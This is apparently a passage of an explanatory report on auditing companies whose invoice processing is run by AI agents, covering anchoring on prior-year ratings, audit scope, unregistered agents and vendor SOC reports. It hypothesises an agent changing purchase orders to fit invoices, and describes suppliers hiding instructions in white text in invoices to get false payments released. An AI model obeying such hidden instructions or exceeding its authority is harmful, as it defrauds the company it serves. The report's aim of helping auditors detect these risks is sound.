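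To test these explanations, the researchers asked participants about their attitudes and looked at whose accuracy pre-filling reduced most. Among auditors who felt more strongly than average that it was acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure, pre-filling reduced the number of correct ratings by an estimated 3.4 out of 14 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. Among auditors who felt this less strongly than average, the reduction was about one rating either way. This fits the implied endorsement explanation. The results also fit the mental effort explanation. Among auditors who cared less about accuracy, and so had more reason to save effort, the reduction was 3.4 ratings without the instruction and 0.3 with it.

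The data did not support anticipated regret as a reason auditors keep last year's ratings, but regret may still play a part because the questions about it did not work as intended. They were meant to separate worry about wrongly changing a rating from worry about wrongly keeping one. The answers instead separated worry about missed misstatements from worry about wasted hours.

The evidence for the other two causes is modest. The key test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.088 for endorsement and 0.049 for effort. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between the auditors might explain the pattern.

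### "Same as last year" in real audits

Auditors call this habit SALY ("same as last year"), and they were talking about it long before anyone tested pre-filled workpapers. In a survey published in 1989, Bedard examined the workpapers of real audits and found that plans for substantive tests were quite stable. When auditors did cut tests, they most often cited strong internal controls and good past results. Bedard found no link between earlier corrections to the accounts and later revisions of the tests.

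Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are audit program plans risk-adjusted?*, studied the audits of receivables at 74 randomly selected manufacturers. The plans changed little over time and were related to only a few of the risks, such as how aggressive the client's management was. The auditors may have kept their plans because the clients had changed little too, but even then the plans should have differed more between high-risk and low-risk clients.

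In experiments, auditors have often been more responsive. Wright and Mock (1988), in *Auditor Evidential Planning Judgments*, describe two from 1981. Mock and Turner found that auditors kept their sample sizes too close to the one in the initial plan, an effect called anchoring, but still planned larger samples when controls got worse. Joyce and Biddle found that auditors were reluctant to reduce samples when controls improved but increased them substantially when controls got worse.

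In *Planned audit hours*, Callahan Hill (2001) did not find that auditors carried over last year's judgments. When asked to be efficient, auditors planned significantly fewer hours than the previous audit had taken, even if that audit had turned up a material error.

Bedard suggests that one reason for the conflict is that changing an audit plan in an experiment rarely costs anything. Another may be how easily auditors could see the change. Callahan Hill asked auditors outright to be efficient, whereas those in the workpaper experiments had to find 14 changes in a description of the client. Auditors may respond well to a change once they have recognised it, and last year's papers may make it harder to recognise.

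Hiding last year's work from auditors would not necessarily lead to a better plan. In *Effects of awareness of prior-year testing strategies and engagement risk*, Fay, Jenkins and Popova (2015) asked 64 practising auditors to plan fraud tests and told only some of them what the team had done the year before. Those who knew stayed close to the old strategy. The others relied on generally known high-risk areas and their firm's standard procedures, though they were more likely to want to consult a forensic specialist when the client was high-risk.

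### The case for defaults

Pre-filled workpapers make audits more consistent across a firm, which helps with quality control, and they discourage needless changes. Auditors with pre-filled papers got 91% of the unchanged risks right, compared with 63% for those with blank papers and no instruction.

Which format produces more correct ratings overall depends on how much has changed. If a share *c* of the risks has changed, the expected accuracy without the instruction is

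- pre-filled: 0.53*c* + 0.91(1 − *c*)
- blank: 0.70*c* + 0.63(1 − *c*)

Blank and pre-filled papers give the same number of correct ratings when *c* is about 0.62. In the experiment 74% of the risks had changed, which favoured blank papers. At most clients, probably fewer than 62% change in a year, so pre-filled papers would usually give more correct ratings. This calculation assumes that the accuracy rates stay the same whatever the mix of risks, and it counts every error equally, although failing to raise the rating for a process that pays out $480 million is much worse than changing a minor rating for no reason.

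### When the client brings in an agent

Suppose last year's workpaper for the invented company lists invoice processing as "automated control, low risk" because the matching program stops any invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. This year's workpaper has the same description already filled in, and it is still true of the program. But the agent now does the work around the program, so the rating should go up. To notice this, the auditor has to read about the new process elsewhere and connect it to a line that still looks correct.

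Keeping last year's rating by default would probably mislead auditors when a client has handed a process to an agent. This is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have asked auditors to rate such a client. Auditors may not be sure whether an agent counts as an automated control, and some think it acceptable to keep last year's rating when unsure. But a new agent that releases payments is hard to miss, and the finance director would probably mention it. Managers also review the ratings that junior staff choose, although Bonner and Majors note that experienced auditors may have a stronger habit of repeating last year's work.

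If the rating stays low, the auditors might plan 25 tests of the agent instead of, say, 60. Even if the agent passed all 25, the highest failure rate the auditors could not rule out would be more than twice as high as after 60 clean tests.

The closest evidence from real audits is about fees. In *Client AI Adoption and Auditing*, Park, Wu and colleagues measured AI adoption from the annual reports of US public companies between 2010 and 2022, and found that using AI in internal processes led to lower audit fees and better reporting discipline, which they interpret as a gain in audit efficiency. Lower fees may have been a sensible response to the AI of those years, but auditors could also learn from that experience to expect less risk whenever a client automates something.

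Thomas Groskopf of the American Institute of CPAs says in the Journal of Accountancy's *Audit smarter by reassessing audit risk* that firms which roll every workpaper forward often end up repeating last year's audit, even though they meant to update it. He suggests having the software carry over only the risks of material misstatement that the team identified in the previous audit. At the invoice company, this would probably remove the "low risk" line and make the auditor reassess the process. Another Journal of Accountancy article recommends starting each audit by assuming that something has changed.

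A more targeted option would be to leave most of the workpaper pre-filled, blank out the ratings for any process an agent has taken over, and give staff the instruction about direction. In the experiment, auditors with blank workpapers and the instruction caught the most changes, but nobody seems to have tested a partly pre-filled workpaper.

### When the audit firm uses AI too

An AI agent may soon fill in the workpaper. According to AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents*, the audit firm EY planned to introduce workpaper agents before the end of 2026. If such an agent reads last year's file first, it may keep last year's risk ratings, as staff do.

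Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs they added a note that the text was a revision, with a supposed earlier score picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average with the note, by up to 0.7 points. In a separate test on a company's classification data, wrong earlier labels blocked 48% of error corrections and turned about 10% of correct judgements into errors. Warning the models to disregard the note did not reduce the overall effect, though it improved accuracy on the company's data.

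The models in these tests, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer current, and other research has produced mixed results. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites studies that found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models, and another that found it persisted in stronger GPT models. Models preferred change in one study of defaults and the status quo in another. An audit firm would need to test its own tool, for instance by having it assess the same client with and without last year's ratings.

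Even if the tool raises the rating, a reviewer may push it back down. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had language models play a senior associate who estimates balances such as the allowance for bad debts. Other characters then told the models that their estimates were too high or too low, without offering new evidence. The models shifted their estimates when the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague or a reviewer from another firm disagreed, but in most of the 12 model settings they kept them when the client's finance chief objected. Wang did not test risk ratings, but if the finding applies to them, a partner who remembers invoice processing as low risk could get the tool to lower its rating just by disagreeing with it. Wang recommends allowing revisions only in response to new evidence.

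## Agents left outside the scope of the audit

Auditors can update a risk rating only for something they have decided to examine. If the invoice company's agent is not on their list, they can rate every listed risk correctly and still sign an opinion without testing the system that releases $480 million of payments.

### How auditors choose what to examine

The PCAOB's AS 2201 has auditors work from the top down. They start with the financial statements and the overall risks to the company's internal control, then look at entity-level controls, which operate across the whole company, such as the audit committee's oversight. Next they identify the significant accounts, those with a reasonable possibility of containing a material misstatement. They judge this as if the company had no controls, so an account can be significant even if the company controls it well.

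Each account involves several implicit claims, called assertions, such as that the recorded debts exist, that none are missing and that the amounts are right. For each assertion that could plausibly be wrong, auditors ask "what could go wrong?" At the invoice company, the money owed to suppliers is clearly a significant account, and one thing that could go wrong is that a false invoice matches a real order. The auditors then look for the controls that would stop this and test the ones that matter to their conclusion. They need not test every control, or two controls that do the same job.

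Auditors look at computer systems as they trace significant accounts, not in a separate exercise, so an agent enters the audit only if they come across it while doing so. This is mostly sensible. If a company has 300 agents that draft emails, the auditors of its accounts have no reason to look at any of them.

Auditors need to find out how the company initiates, authorises, processes and records a transaction, and where a material misstatement could arise. They usually do this with a walkthrough, in which they follow a transaction using the same documents and systems as the staff and ask about other types of transaction. This takes judgement, so the auditors must do it themselves or supervise whoever does. A clerk can explain what happens when a delivery record is missing. Once the agent has taken over, there may be nobody in the department who knows, and the clerk may describe the old process.

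Auditors may also leave out whole locations or business units that present no reasonable possibility, either individually or together, of a material misstatement in the group's accounts. At the remaining lower-risk locations, they can first check whether entity-level controls give them enough evidence, and can take account of internal auditors' work.

Suppose the invoice company has a small office that spends $1 million a year, and the auditors leave it out of the audit. Two programmers at that office then build the agent and maintain it for the whole company. The office still spends as little as before, but its staff can now change how the company pays all its suppliers. The rule concerns a location's risk, so careful auditors would bring the office back into the audit, while auditors who simply rank locations by spending would still leave it out.

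### An agent that the inventory omits or misdescribes

Auditors seldom search a company's computers. They ask for its inventory of systems, which the company typically updates when someone buys software or finishes an IT project. If the payables manager switches on an agent feature in software the company already uses, neither event occurs, so nothing prompts anyone to add the agent to the inventory. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) warns that AI is easy enough to adopt that "shadow AI", which people run outside formal IT oversight, can start this way.

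The auditors might notice that exceptions are still being cleared although the clerks who used to clear them have moved to other jobs. To find the agent directly, they need a list of agents that does not depend on anyone having reported them. The audit method of Ghanem and Al-Bander begins with an inventory of each agent's identity, tools, permissions and the systems it acts on. A third party can check the inventory against the system that issues log-ins, the store that holds passwords and keys, and the settings of the gateway that agents' traffic passes through. The model vendor's bills would also be a useful check.

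A company's records can also list an agent as a person. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, organisations were applying human identity policies to agents and relying on shared credentials with broad permissions. At the invoice company, the payments system might show the agent as "J. Miller, accounts payable". A manager confirms that J. Miller should have access, and the auditors accept the account as properly approved. They have tested who may use the system but not how this user decides what to pay. The activity log would reveal the agent, because the account handles about 1,100 invoices a day, including weekends. Comparing the accounts with the payroll would also reveal it if the company made up J. Miller, but not if the agent uses a real employee's account. In that case, the auditors have to look at the account's hours and volumes.

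When the inventory describes the agent as an ordinary application, the mistake is harder to spot because the entry is nearly right. The vendor may have added the agent in an upgrade to payables software that the company bought years ago. The inventory still lists "invoice processing software", so the auditors class the software as an automated control and plan far too few tests. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), saw a similar tendency among large banks, insurers and pension funds to treat AI risk as "just another technology". The auditors could catch the error by running a few disputed invoices several times, since an agent may settle the same dispute in different ways.

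COSO recommends classifying AI by what it does, because product names keep changing. The invoice agent would fit at least three of COSO's eight types, since it extracts data from documents, processes transactions, and carries out multi-step tasks with little human input. The auditors could plan different tests for each type. But COSO's examples of transaction processing include matching supplier invoices to purchase orders, which the company's fixed program also does, so the auditors still have to ask whether the software follows rules that someone wrote or works out its own steps.

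### An agent that crosses the boundary of the audit

Listing the systems that hold financial records is a convenient way to define the scope, but it can leave out an agent that runs elsewhere and has access to those systems. At the invoice company, the list would contain the purchasing system, the payments system and the ledger. Suppose the agent runs in the tool that manages the company's shared mailboxes. The auditors leave this tool off the list because it holds no accounting records, but the agent uses its connection to the payments system to update suppliers' bank details. The payments log records these changes under an account called "mail integration", which nobody on the audit team recognises.

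To find agents left outside the scope, auditors can list every account and connection that can write to each system they are auditing, then identify what uses it. If a vendor runs the connected tool, the vendor's own audit report may have a different scope.

AS 2201 requires auditors to understand how the company initiates and authorises transactions, wherever that happens, so this agent was always in scope. Auditors wrongly exclude it when they set the scope from a list of systems instead.

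An audit that includes every system can still miss the agent, because audit teams often divide the work by system. Suppose a supplier writes that its invoice is higher than the order because fuel costs have gone up. The agent reads the message, raises the price on the order and releases the payment. The mailbox, purchasing and payments logs each show an action that the agent has permission to take, and the matching program passes the invoice because the order now agrees with it. Nobody has tested whether the agent should be able to change an order to fit an invoice.

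The auditors would see the problem if they followed this invoice through all three logs. They could also define the scope by the agent's actions, such as "everything the agent did in connection with a supplier invoice this year, in any system". They could then sort the invoices by the route the agent took and walk through at least one for each route. This works best if the company gives an invoice the same reference number in every log, because otherwise the auditors have to reconstruct the route from times and amounts.

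### An agent that arrives after the walkthrough

Suppose the auditors do their walkthrough in May, and their workpapers describe a clerk who phones the warehouse about each exception. The agent goes live in October. The auditors' later sample includes a November exception that was resolved in 40 seconds, with no record of a call.

Auditors have always had to deal with changes during the year, but agents may make them more frequent. In June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that only a small group of people could change traditional financial reporting systems, whereas companies now expect employees at all levels to find uses for AI. Dusza asked how often companies update their risk assessments in response, according to Ho (2026), in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*. The SEC's accountants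 were considering reminders on the subject but no detailed rules.

In their enquiries before year-end, auditors can identify a new agent by asking whether any work has moved from a person to software since May, as well as whether any control has changed. They can also look for accounts and connections that the company has created since the walkthrough, and repeat the walkthrough if any of them involve payments.

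The agent could also go live after year-end but before the auditors sign their report, say on 20 January. For this period, the PCAOB requires the auditors to ask management about changes to internal control and to get the answers confirmed in writing. They should also look at any new reports from internal auditors and regulators. Their opinion concerns 31 December, when the clerks were still doing the work, so the new agent does not undermine it. But if the change has a material effect on internal control, the auditors should add a paragraph describing the change. Otherwise, an investor who reads in March that the controls were effective will not know that some of them no longer exist.

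### Intact records and complete records

Most of these checks depend on logs, and a log that nobody has tampered with can still leave things out. In the first version of their paper, from September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander graded evidence by who could have altered it. In October, Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, applied the grades to Certisyn's own records and proposed that each record also include a statement of what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander added his proposal and measurements to a revised version.

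Certisyn's software read 3,413 public web addresses, some of them more than once, and computed a fingerprint of what it found. Hillier had to exclude 82 addresses, or 2.4%, because the software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, it stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. The other eight were compressed files that exceeded the limit when the software expanded them. The fingerprint of a partly read page is correct, and anyone can confirm that the record is unaltered, but the fingerprint is evidence only about the part the software read.

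Hillier also found 298 pages that had changed between readings. The length stayed the same in 294 of them, so a check on length alone would have missed almost every change. These figures come from web pages and do not measure how often agents' logs are incomplete, but they show that a record can be incomplete without anyone having tampered with it.

Under the proposal, every record that an audit opinion depends on carries a declared scope with three parts. For the invoice agent's payment log, it might look like this:

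| What the record declares | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the reading finished | The export ran to the last entry on 31 December |
| The population it comes from | All payments released through the agent's own account since 1 January |
| What it excludes, and why | Two days in June, when the agent was down and staff released payments by hand |

If a record has no declared scope, auditors may use it only to draw conclusions about what it contains. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration of scope separate from their grade for tampering because someone may have altered a complete log, and a partial log may be secure.

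Every line in the table could be true even if a second agent were releasing payments through a clerk's account. The auditors therefore need to compare the log with an outside source, such as the bank's records. If the log contains 371,000 payments and the bank's records contain 400,000, the company should be able to explain who or what released the other 29,000, which come to about $35 million at the average invoice value. Even if the totals were equal, the auditors would have to match the payments individually, just as equal lengths did not show that the web pages were unchanged.

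### How many agents go unregistered

According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82% of surveyed organisations had discovered at least one agent or automated workflow in the past year that was unknown to their security or IT staff. Yet 68% said they had high visibility into their agents. The unknown ones most often turned up in scripting environments, language model platforms, online business software with built-in automation, and workflows built by developers. An auditor working from a list of accounting systems would probably miss most of these places.

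In a survey of 418 IT and security respondents, 82% had found previously unknown agents and 41% had done so more than once, as Salivio reported in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026). Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026) claimed that 82% of organisations have unknown agents running, but an organisation that has discovered an agent now knows about it, and the discovery may even show that its searches work. The 82% also includes workflows that may not be agents, and the published results do not show how many had access to financial records.

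Okta's survey had similar results. Fewer than half of the security executives could confidently say where their agents were, what those agents could access and what they were authorised to do. But Okta also benefits from worrying answers, because it sells software for managing identities.

Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026), based on responses from 135 senior leaders at large banks, reports that 72% of banks have less than half of their AI use cases in a central register. This figure is probably wrong. The report also puts the average share registered at 68% for banks that regulators consider systemically important and 73% for other major banks. If 72% of banks had registered less than half and the rest had registered everything, the average would still be below 64%, so these figures cannot all be right. Even if the averages are correct, about three in ten use cases are missing from the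 typical register.

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) reviewed a selection of large Australian institutions and found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. Many of the institutions relied on written policies or on detecting misuse afterwards instead of blocking it. Their access management had not adjusted to agents, and assurance work often lagged behind deployment. APRA did not say how many institutions had each problem. It now expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI tools and uses. Quartz (2026) reported that US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their updated guidance and planned a separate request for information. A US bank that lists only the models covered by that guidance would leave out its agents.

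### Whether ordinary methods are enough

Some auditors think their existing methods can deal with all this. Josh Robinson, chief audit executive of the commercial space station builder Vast Space, argued at a software vendor's conference that auditors can apply their usual tests of completeness and accuracy to each step of an agent's work, according to Anthony (2026), in *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap*. COSO also keeps its existing framework and adds practices such as a named owner for every AI tool. In RSM Canada's *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance*, risk managers are responsible for maintaining an inventory of AI capabilities, and internal auditors for including AI in their planning and scoping. With an accurate inventory, the auditors would know that the agent exists and what it is. A careful walkthrough, repeated when the process changes,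 should reveal most of what else they need to know.

This is convincing when the agent is central to the process. Competent auditors who follow an invoice through the payables department will notice that no person handled it, even if the agent is missing from the inventory.

A walkthrough is less likely to reveal an agent that handles only a few of the transactions. Suppose clerks still process most invoices, but one clerk has set up an agent that handles 3% of them, or 12,000 invoices a year worth $14.4 million. If the auditors pick one invoice at random for their walkthrough, they have a 3% chance of picking one the agent handled. If they pick five, the chance of including at least one is 14%, and they would need to pick 99 to raise it to 95%. The real odds of finding the agent are better because auditors also ask about other kinds of transaction, and someone may mention it, though a clerk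 who set it up without permission has a reason not to.

The argument also assumes a good inventory, and the surveys suggest that many companies lack one, even allowing for possible bias from the surveys' funders. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. No published study seems to have measured how often auditors of accounts overlook an agent. Until one does, it is safer to start with the payments system's own list of accounts and connections that can release or change a payment, because an agent that pays suppliers has to use one of them, even if nobody registered it.

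## Relying on a vendor's SOC report

The payments system's list of accounts may lead the auditors to an agent that runs on someone else's computers. Suppose the invoice company bought its agent from a software vendor, and the vendor's software passes each invoice to a language model run by another company. The auditors can't inspect the vendor's code or question its programmers whenever they like, and the vendor doesn't want a visit from every client's auditors, so it pays an accountant to examine its controls and gives all its clients the resulting SOC report.

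### When the report counts as evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 2601* covers audits of companies that use a service organization, an outside provider whose work forms part of the company's information system. It applies when the provider affects how the company initiates, processes or records its transactions, but not when a bank only carries out payments the company has specifically authorised. The invoice agent decides which payments to make, so the auditors have to consider the vendor's controls.

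AS 2601 describes two kinds of report, which accountants call Type 1 and Type 2. In a Type 1 report, the vendor's accountant (the service auditor) gives an opinion on whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the service auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the tests and their results. A Type 1 report helps the client's auditors understand the system and plan their work, but it gives them no evidence that the controls worked, so they can't use it to justify less testing.

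The client's auditors need to read the test results in a Type 2 report, as well as check its period and coverage, because the service auditor can give a favourable opinion even when some tests fail. For example, the service auditor might find that 2 of 25 former employees kept their log-ins for a week and still conclude that the access controls worked.

One SOC report may have to serve the auditors of hundreds of clients, so the PCAOB requires each auditor to decide whether the report's tests matter for their own client's accounts. They should also ask about the service auditor's reputation, competence and independence. The service auditor should be independent of the vendor but need not be independent of each client. If the client's auditors have doubts, they can visit the service auditor, discuss the work and review the test plans.

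The client's auditors remain responsible for their whole opinion and may not cite the service auditor's report as part of its basis. If they can't get enough evidence about the vendor to audit the accounts, they must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

### SOC 1 and SOC 2

A SOC report's type shows whether anyone tested the controls over a period, and its number shows what the controls are for. SOC 1 reports concern clients' financial reporting. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) lists five categories that SOC 2 reports can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) publishes the Trust Services Criteria for these categories.

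Only the Security category is mandatory, according to the Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)*, and the vendor chooses whether to add others. *Understanding the Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, lists nine families of controls under Security, including access, system operations and change management. Most of these overlap with the IT general controls that auditors already test at the client. A Security-only report can therefore support the conclusion that strangers can't rewrite the agent's instructions, but it offers little evidence that the agent pays the right suppliers.

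Processing integrity is closer to what the auditors need, because it concerns whether processing is complete, accurate and authorised. A SOC 1 Type 2 report would usually be better, since the service auditor would have chosen the tests with clients' financial statements in mind. The vendor decides which report to commission, though the PCAOB recommends discussing the choice with clients. A vendor whose clients mostly ask about data security may have only a SOC 2 report.

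### Where the coverage stops

The wording of a SOC report can be narrow, as two examples show. QuesTek (2026), a materials design company, published a SOC 2 Type 2 report on its ICMD Digital Platform for 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026. Mango (2026) published one on its practice management software for accountants. Both reports cover only the Security category. In each, the service auditor considered whether controls gave reasonable assurance that the company's "service commitments and system requirements were achieved".

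The vendor chooses the commitments that the service auditor tests. If the vendor of an invoice agent promises to keep clients' data secure but says nothing about how accurately the agent handles invoices, the service auditor has no accuracy commitment to test. The client's auditors should read the commitments before they read the service auditor's opinion.

Anyone relying on a vendor's SOC report should read the system description, where the vendor lists the services, software and controls the report covers. If the vendor added the agent to older invoice-matching software and the description still covers only that software, a clean opinion gives no assurance about the agent, even though the report's cover names the vendor and the product.

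A SOC report can also leave out a subcontractor's controls. Under the carve-out method, the vendor's description names the services the subcontractor provides but omits its controls, and the service auditor does not test them. The inclusive method covers both companies' controls but needs the subcontractor's cooperation, which a large model company would probably not give to every software vendor that uses its model. The PCAOB's *AI 18* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") includes guidance on providers that use other providers.

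When the vendor's SOC report carves out the model company, the service auditor might test the vendor's supervision by checking that the vendor reads the model company's own SOC report every year. To learn about the model company's controls, the client's auditors need that company's report, which may in turn carve out the business that hosts its computers.

Finally, the vendor may have designed its controls on the assumption that clients run some of their own. If the service auditor's opinion depends on these client-side controls, the PCAOB requires the client's auditors to evaluate whether the client applies them. For instance, the vendor might assume that each client removes former employees' accounts and has a manager approve every payment before release. The second assumption was correct when clerks used the software, but the agent at the invoice company now releases payments without prior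 approval. The vendor's controls may therefore not achieve their objective there, even if they passed every test.

### A clean report on the invoice agent

Suppose the vendor gives the invoice company a SOC 2 Type 2 report covering 1 October to 30 September. The description includes the agent, but the report covers only Security and carves out the model company. The service auditor found no failures. The table shows how far the auditors could use this report to answer their questions.

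| Question about the agent | What the report offers | What else could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the vendor restrict access to its systems? | Evidence from tests over the year | The auditors still check access on the company's side |
| Did the vendor approve changes to its software? | Evidence from a sample of changes | A full list of changes that affected this client |
| Did a new model make more mistakes? | Usually nothing | The same invoices run through both versions |
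| How often does the agent mishandle this company's invoices? | Nothing | A random sample of the company's own invoices |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in an invoice? | Nothing, unless the service auditor lists a test of this | Attempts to get false invoices paid |
| Did the model company control its own changes? | Nothing, because of the carve-out | The model company's report and a record of model versions |

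The first two rows are useful. If anyone at the vendor could change the agent's instructions without approval, the auditors could put little trust in their own tests of the agent, because it might behave differently the next day. But a sound change process doesn't show that each change was an improvement. The service auditor might pick 25 changes and confirm that someone tested and approved each one. If the test was a trial on 60 invoices, a model that fails on 1% of invoices would more often than not get through it without a single failure, so the change control could work as designed and still let in a worse model.

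Error rates would be hard to get from the report even if the vendor added processing integrity. Suppose the service auditor checked 60 transactions chosen at random from the vendor's 500 equally sized clients. The chance that none of them belonged to the invoice company is (1 − 1/500)^60, or 89%. This hardly matters for a payroll program that applies the same formula for every client. But each client gives the agent its own instructions, payment policy and suppliers, so good results at other clients are weak evidence about this one. If the agent mishandled 20% of one client's invoices and no other client's, the average failure rate across all 500 clients would be 0.04%.

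Hidden instructions are a problem even when access controls work. A supplier can hide an instruction in an invoice, in white text on a white background, without breaking into anything, because the company accepts suppliers' invoices and lets the agent act on them. A service auditor could find passwords, firewalls and user permissions all in order without learning whether the agent would obey the hidden instruction.

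A vendor can close some of these gaps under the existing criteria. *AI controls for SOC 2 reports*, by the audit and advisory firm Baker Tilly, recommends building AI-specific risks into the current SOC 2 framework. For example, the invoice agent's vendor could adopt a rule to release a new model only after that model has handled 3,000 test invoices with at most three mistakes. If the vendor includes the rule in its system description, the service auditor can test whether the vendor followed it.

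Under AS 2601, the client's auditors may also ask, through their client, for the service auditor to carry out agreed procedures beyond the standard report. For example, they could request a trial on 300 of the invoice company's past invoices, with the right answers worked out beforehand. This would produce a failure rate for the company's own mix of suppliers, which is much more useful than additional detail about password controls.

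### The months after the report ends

The vendor's report covers the period to 30 September, three months before the company's year ends on 31 December. In those three months the agent handles about 100,000 invoices worth about $120 million. The PCAOB requires additional procedures when significant time has passed since the service auditor's tests, but its paragraphs on service organizations don't define "significant".

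The auditors first ask the company's managers whether they know of any changes in the vendor's controls since the period the SOC report covers. Managers might have received a notice from the vendor, dealt with new staff there, signed a changed contract, seen differences in the vendor's reports or found errors in its processing. The auditors then decide whether they need more evidence. They are more likely to need it if a long time has passed since that period, the vendor's work is important, there are known errors or the changes are significant.

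These enquiries work best when a client would notice the change. If the vendor moves the agent to a new model on 15 November, the contract, the contacts and the layout of the reports may stay the same. The new model would handle about 51,000 invoices, worth $62 million, before the end of the year. Vendors often supply a "bridge letter" stating that their controls haven't changed materially since the report. That could be true if the vendor followed its usual change process, but the letter would not show how well the new model handles invoices.

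The auditors should therefore ask the vendor directly which models and instructions the agent used after 30 September. If the answer is unclear, they can visit the vendor and do their own tests, or ask for a service auditor to do them. The PCAOB also lets them evaluate procedures performed by the company's managers, which may be the cheapest option.

### Checks the client can run itself

AS 2601 gives the example of a company that sends its payroll to an outside provider and recalculates some of the results itself. If the company does this well, its auditors can test the recalculation and rely less on the provider's controls, or perhaps not at all.

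The invoice company could do the same with its agent by having staff check 300 randomly chosen payments against the original documents each quarter. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours. They would test the vendor's software, the carved-out model and the company's own settings together.

The PCAOB cautions that client-side controls may be impracticable when the provider initiates, executes and accounts for the transactions, as this agent does. A company that received only a monthly total from its provider would have nothing to check the total against. The invoice company still has its invoices, orders and delivery records, so it can check payments against them as long as it doesn't leave the agent with the only copies. These checks would probably give the auditors better evidence about payments than the vendor's SOC 2 report, although the report would still be useful for access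 and change controls that the company can't see.

### The quality of SOC 2 work in 2026

Even a report with the right scope is only as reliable as the service auditor's work. The February 2026 Journal of Accountancy article describes dozens of technology companies that sell tools for SOC examinations. The tools can pull evidence directly from a vendor's systems, so the vendor doesn't have to send dozens of screenshots. But some sellers promise "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most sellers aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some send customers to networks of accounting firms, many of them small. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of SOC 2 reports a year.

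Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said speed may be reducing quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, a group member from the compliance firm Schellman, described reports that were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". According to the article, rushed examinations may also rely too heavily on questioning the vendor, the weakest way to test a control.

Linton and O'Brien work for firms that compete with the fast providers, and the article doesn't estimate how many reports are poor. The sellers argue that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But the AICPA was concerned enough to change how it oversees this work. In the United States, accountants from outside a firm periodically check its engagements, a process called peer review. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert the AICPA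 issued to these reviewers in May 2026.

The alert warns that reviewing one SOC 2 file is often not enough, since a copied report can look sensible on its own. Reviewers should ask how the firm uses outside platforms, whether its timelines are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If they see an elevated risk, they may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm didn't respond to each client's risks. Reviewers would then probably classify the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects. The firm might have to revise its quality procedures or have an outside party review its completed engagements. The AICPA also planned to contact review teams early, starting on 1 June.

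The invoice company's auditors can't easily make the same comparison, because service auditors restrict SOC 2 reports to specified readers. But a company that uses several software vendors may hold two reports from the same accounting firm and can compare them. It can also check whether the tests fit the product. If the vendor sells an agent and the report covers backups and passwords but not the model or its instructions, the service auditor may have used a template for ordinary software.

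The tool seller's role can also threaten the service auditor's independence. A service auditor who gets most of their work through one seller has a reason not to disappoint that seller's customers. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, a service auditor must be independent of the seller as well as the vendor if the seller counts as a "responsible party" for what the auditor examines. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox*, citing that article, names undue influence and self-interest as the most common threats in these arrangements. The client's auditors could ask who introduced the service auditor to the vendor and who pays the fee.

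There is less evidence about how well people read the reports. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2017) noted in an alert to auditors of brokers and dealers that it can be hard to understand how an outside provider produces its information. Flood and Charne (2026) warn on *A&A Update with Matt Charne*, a podcast for accountants in New Jersey, that relying too much on SOC 2 reports is risky. These practitioners' warnings don't measure how often auditors rely too much on SOC reports. A clean opinion might discourage further questions the way a pre-filled risk rating does, but the workpaper experiments didn't test SOC reports.

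### Criteria for AI

SOC 2 has no AI-specific criteria in force yet. In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria, with new points of focus on model monitoring, prompt manipulation and the risks of automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). In November it proposed changes to the criteria for system descriptions (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA's certification of AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is a separate scheme (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

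In its October practice aid, the AICPA advises the client's auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, and explains how AI differs from standard automation, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). An auditor who follows this advice should at least notice that the vendor's "invoice software" is an agent, and can then look for it in the system description.

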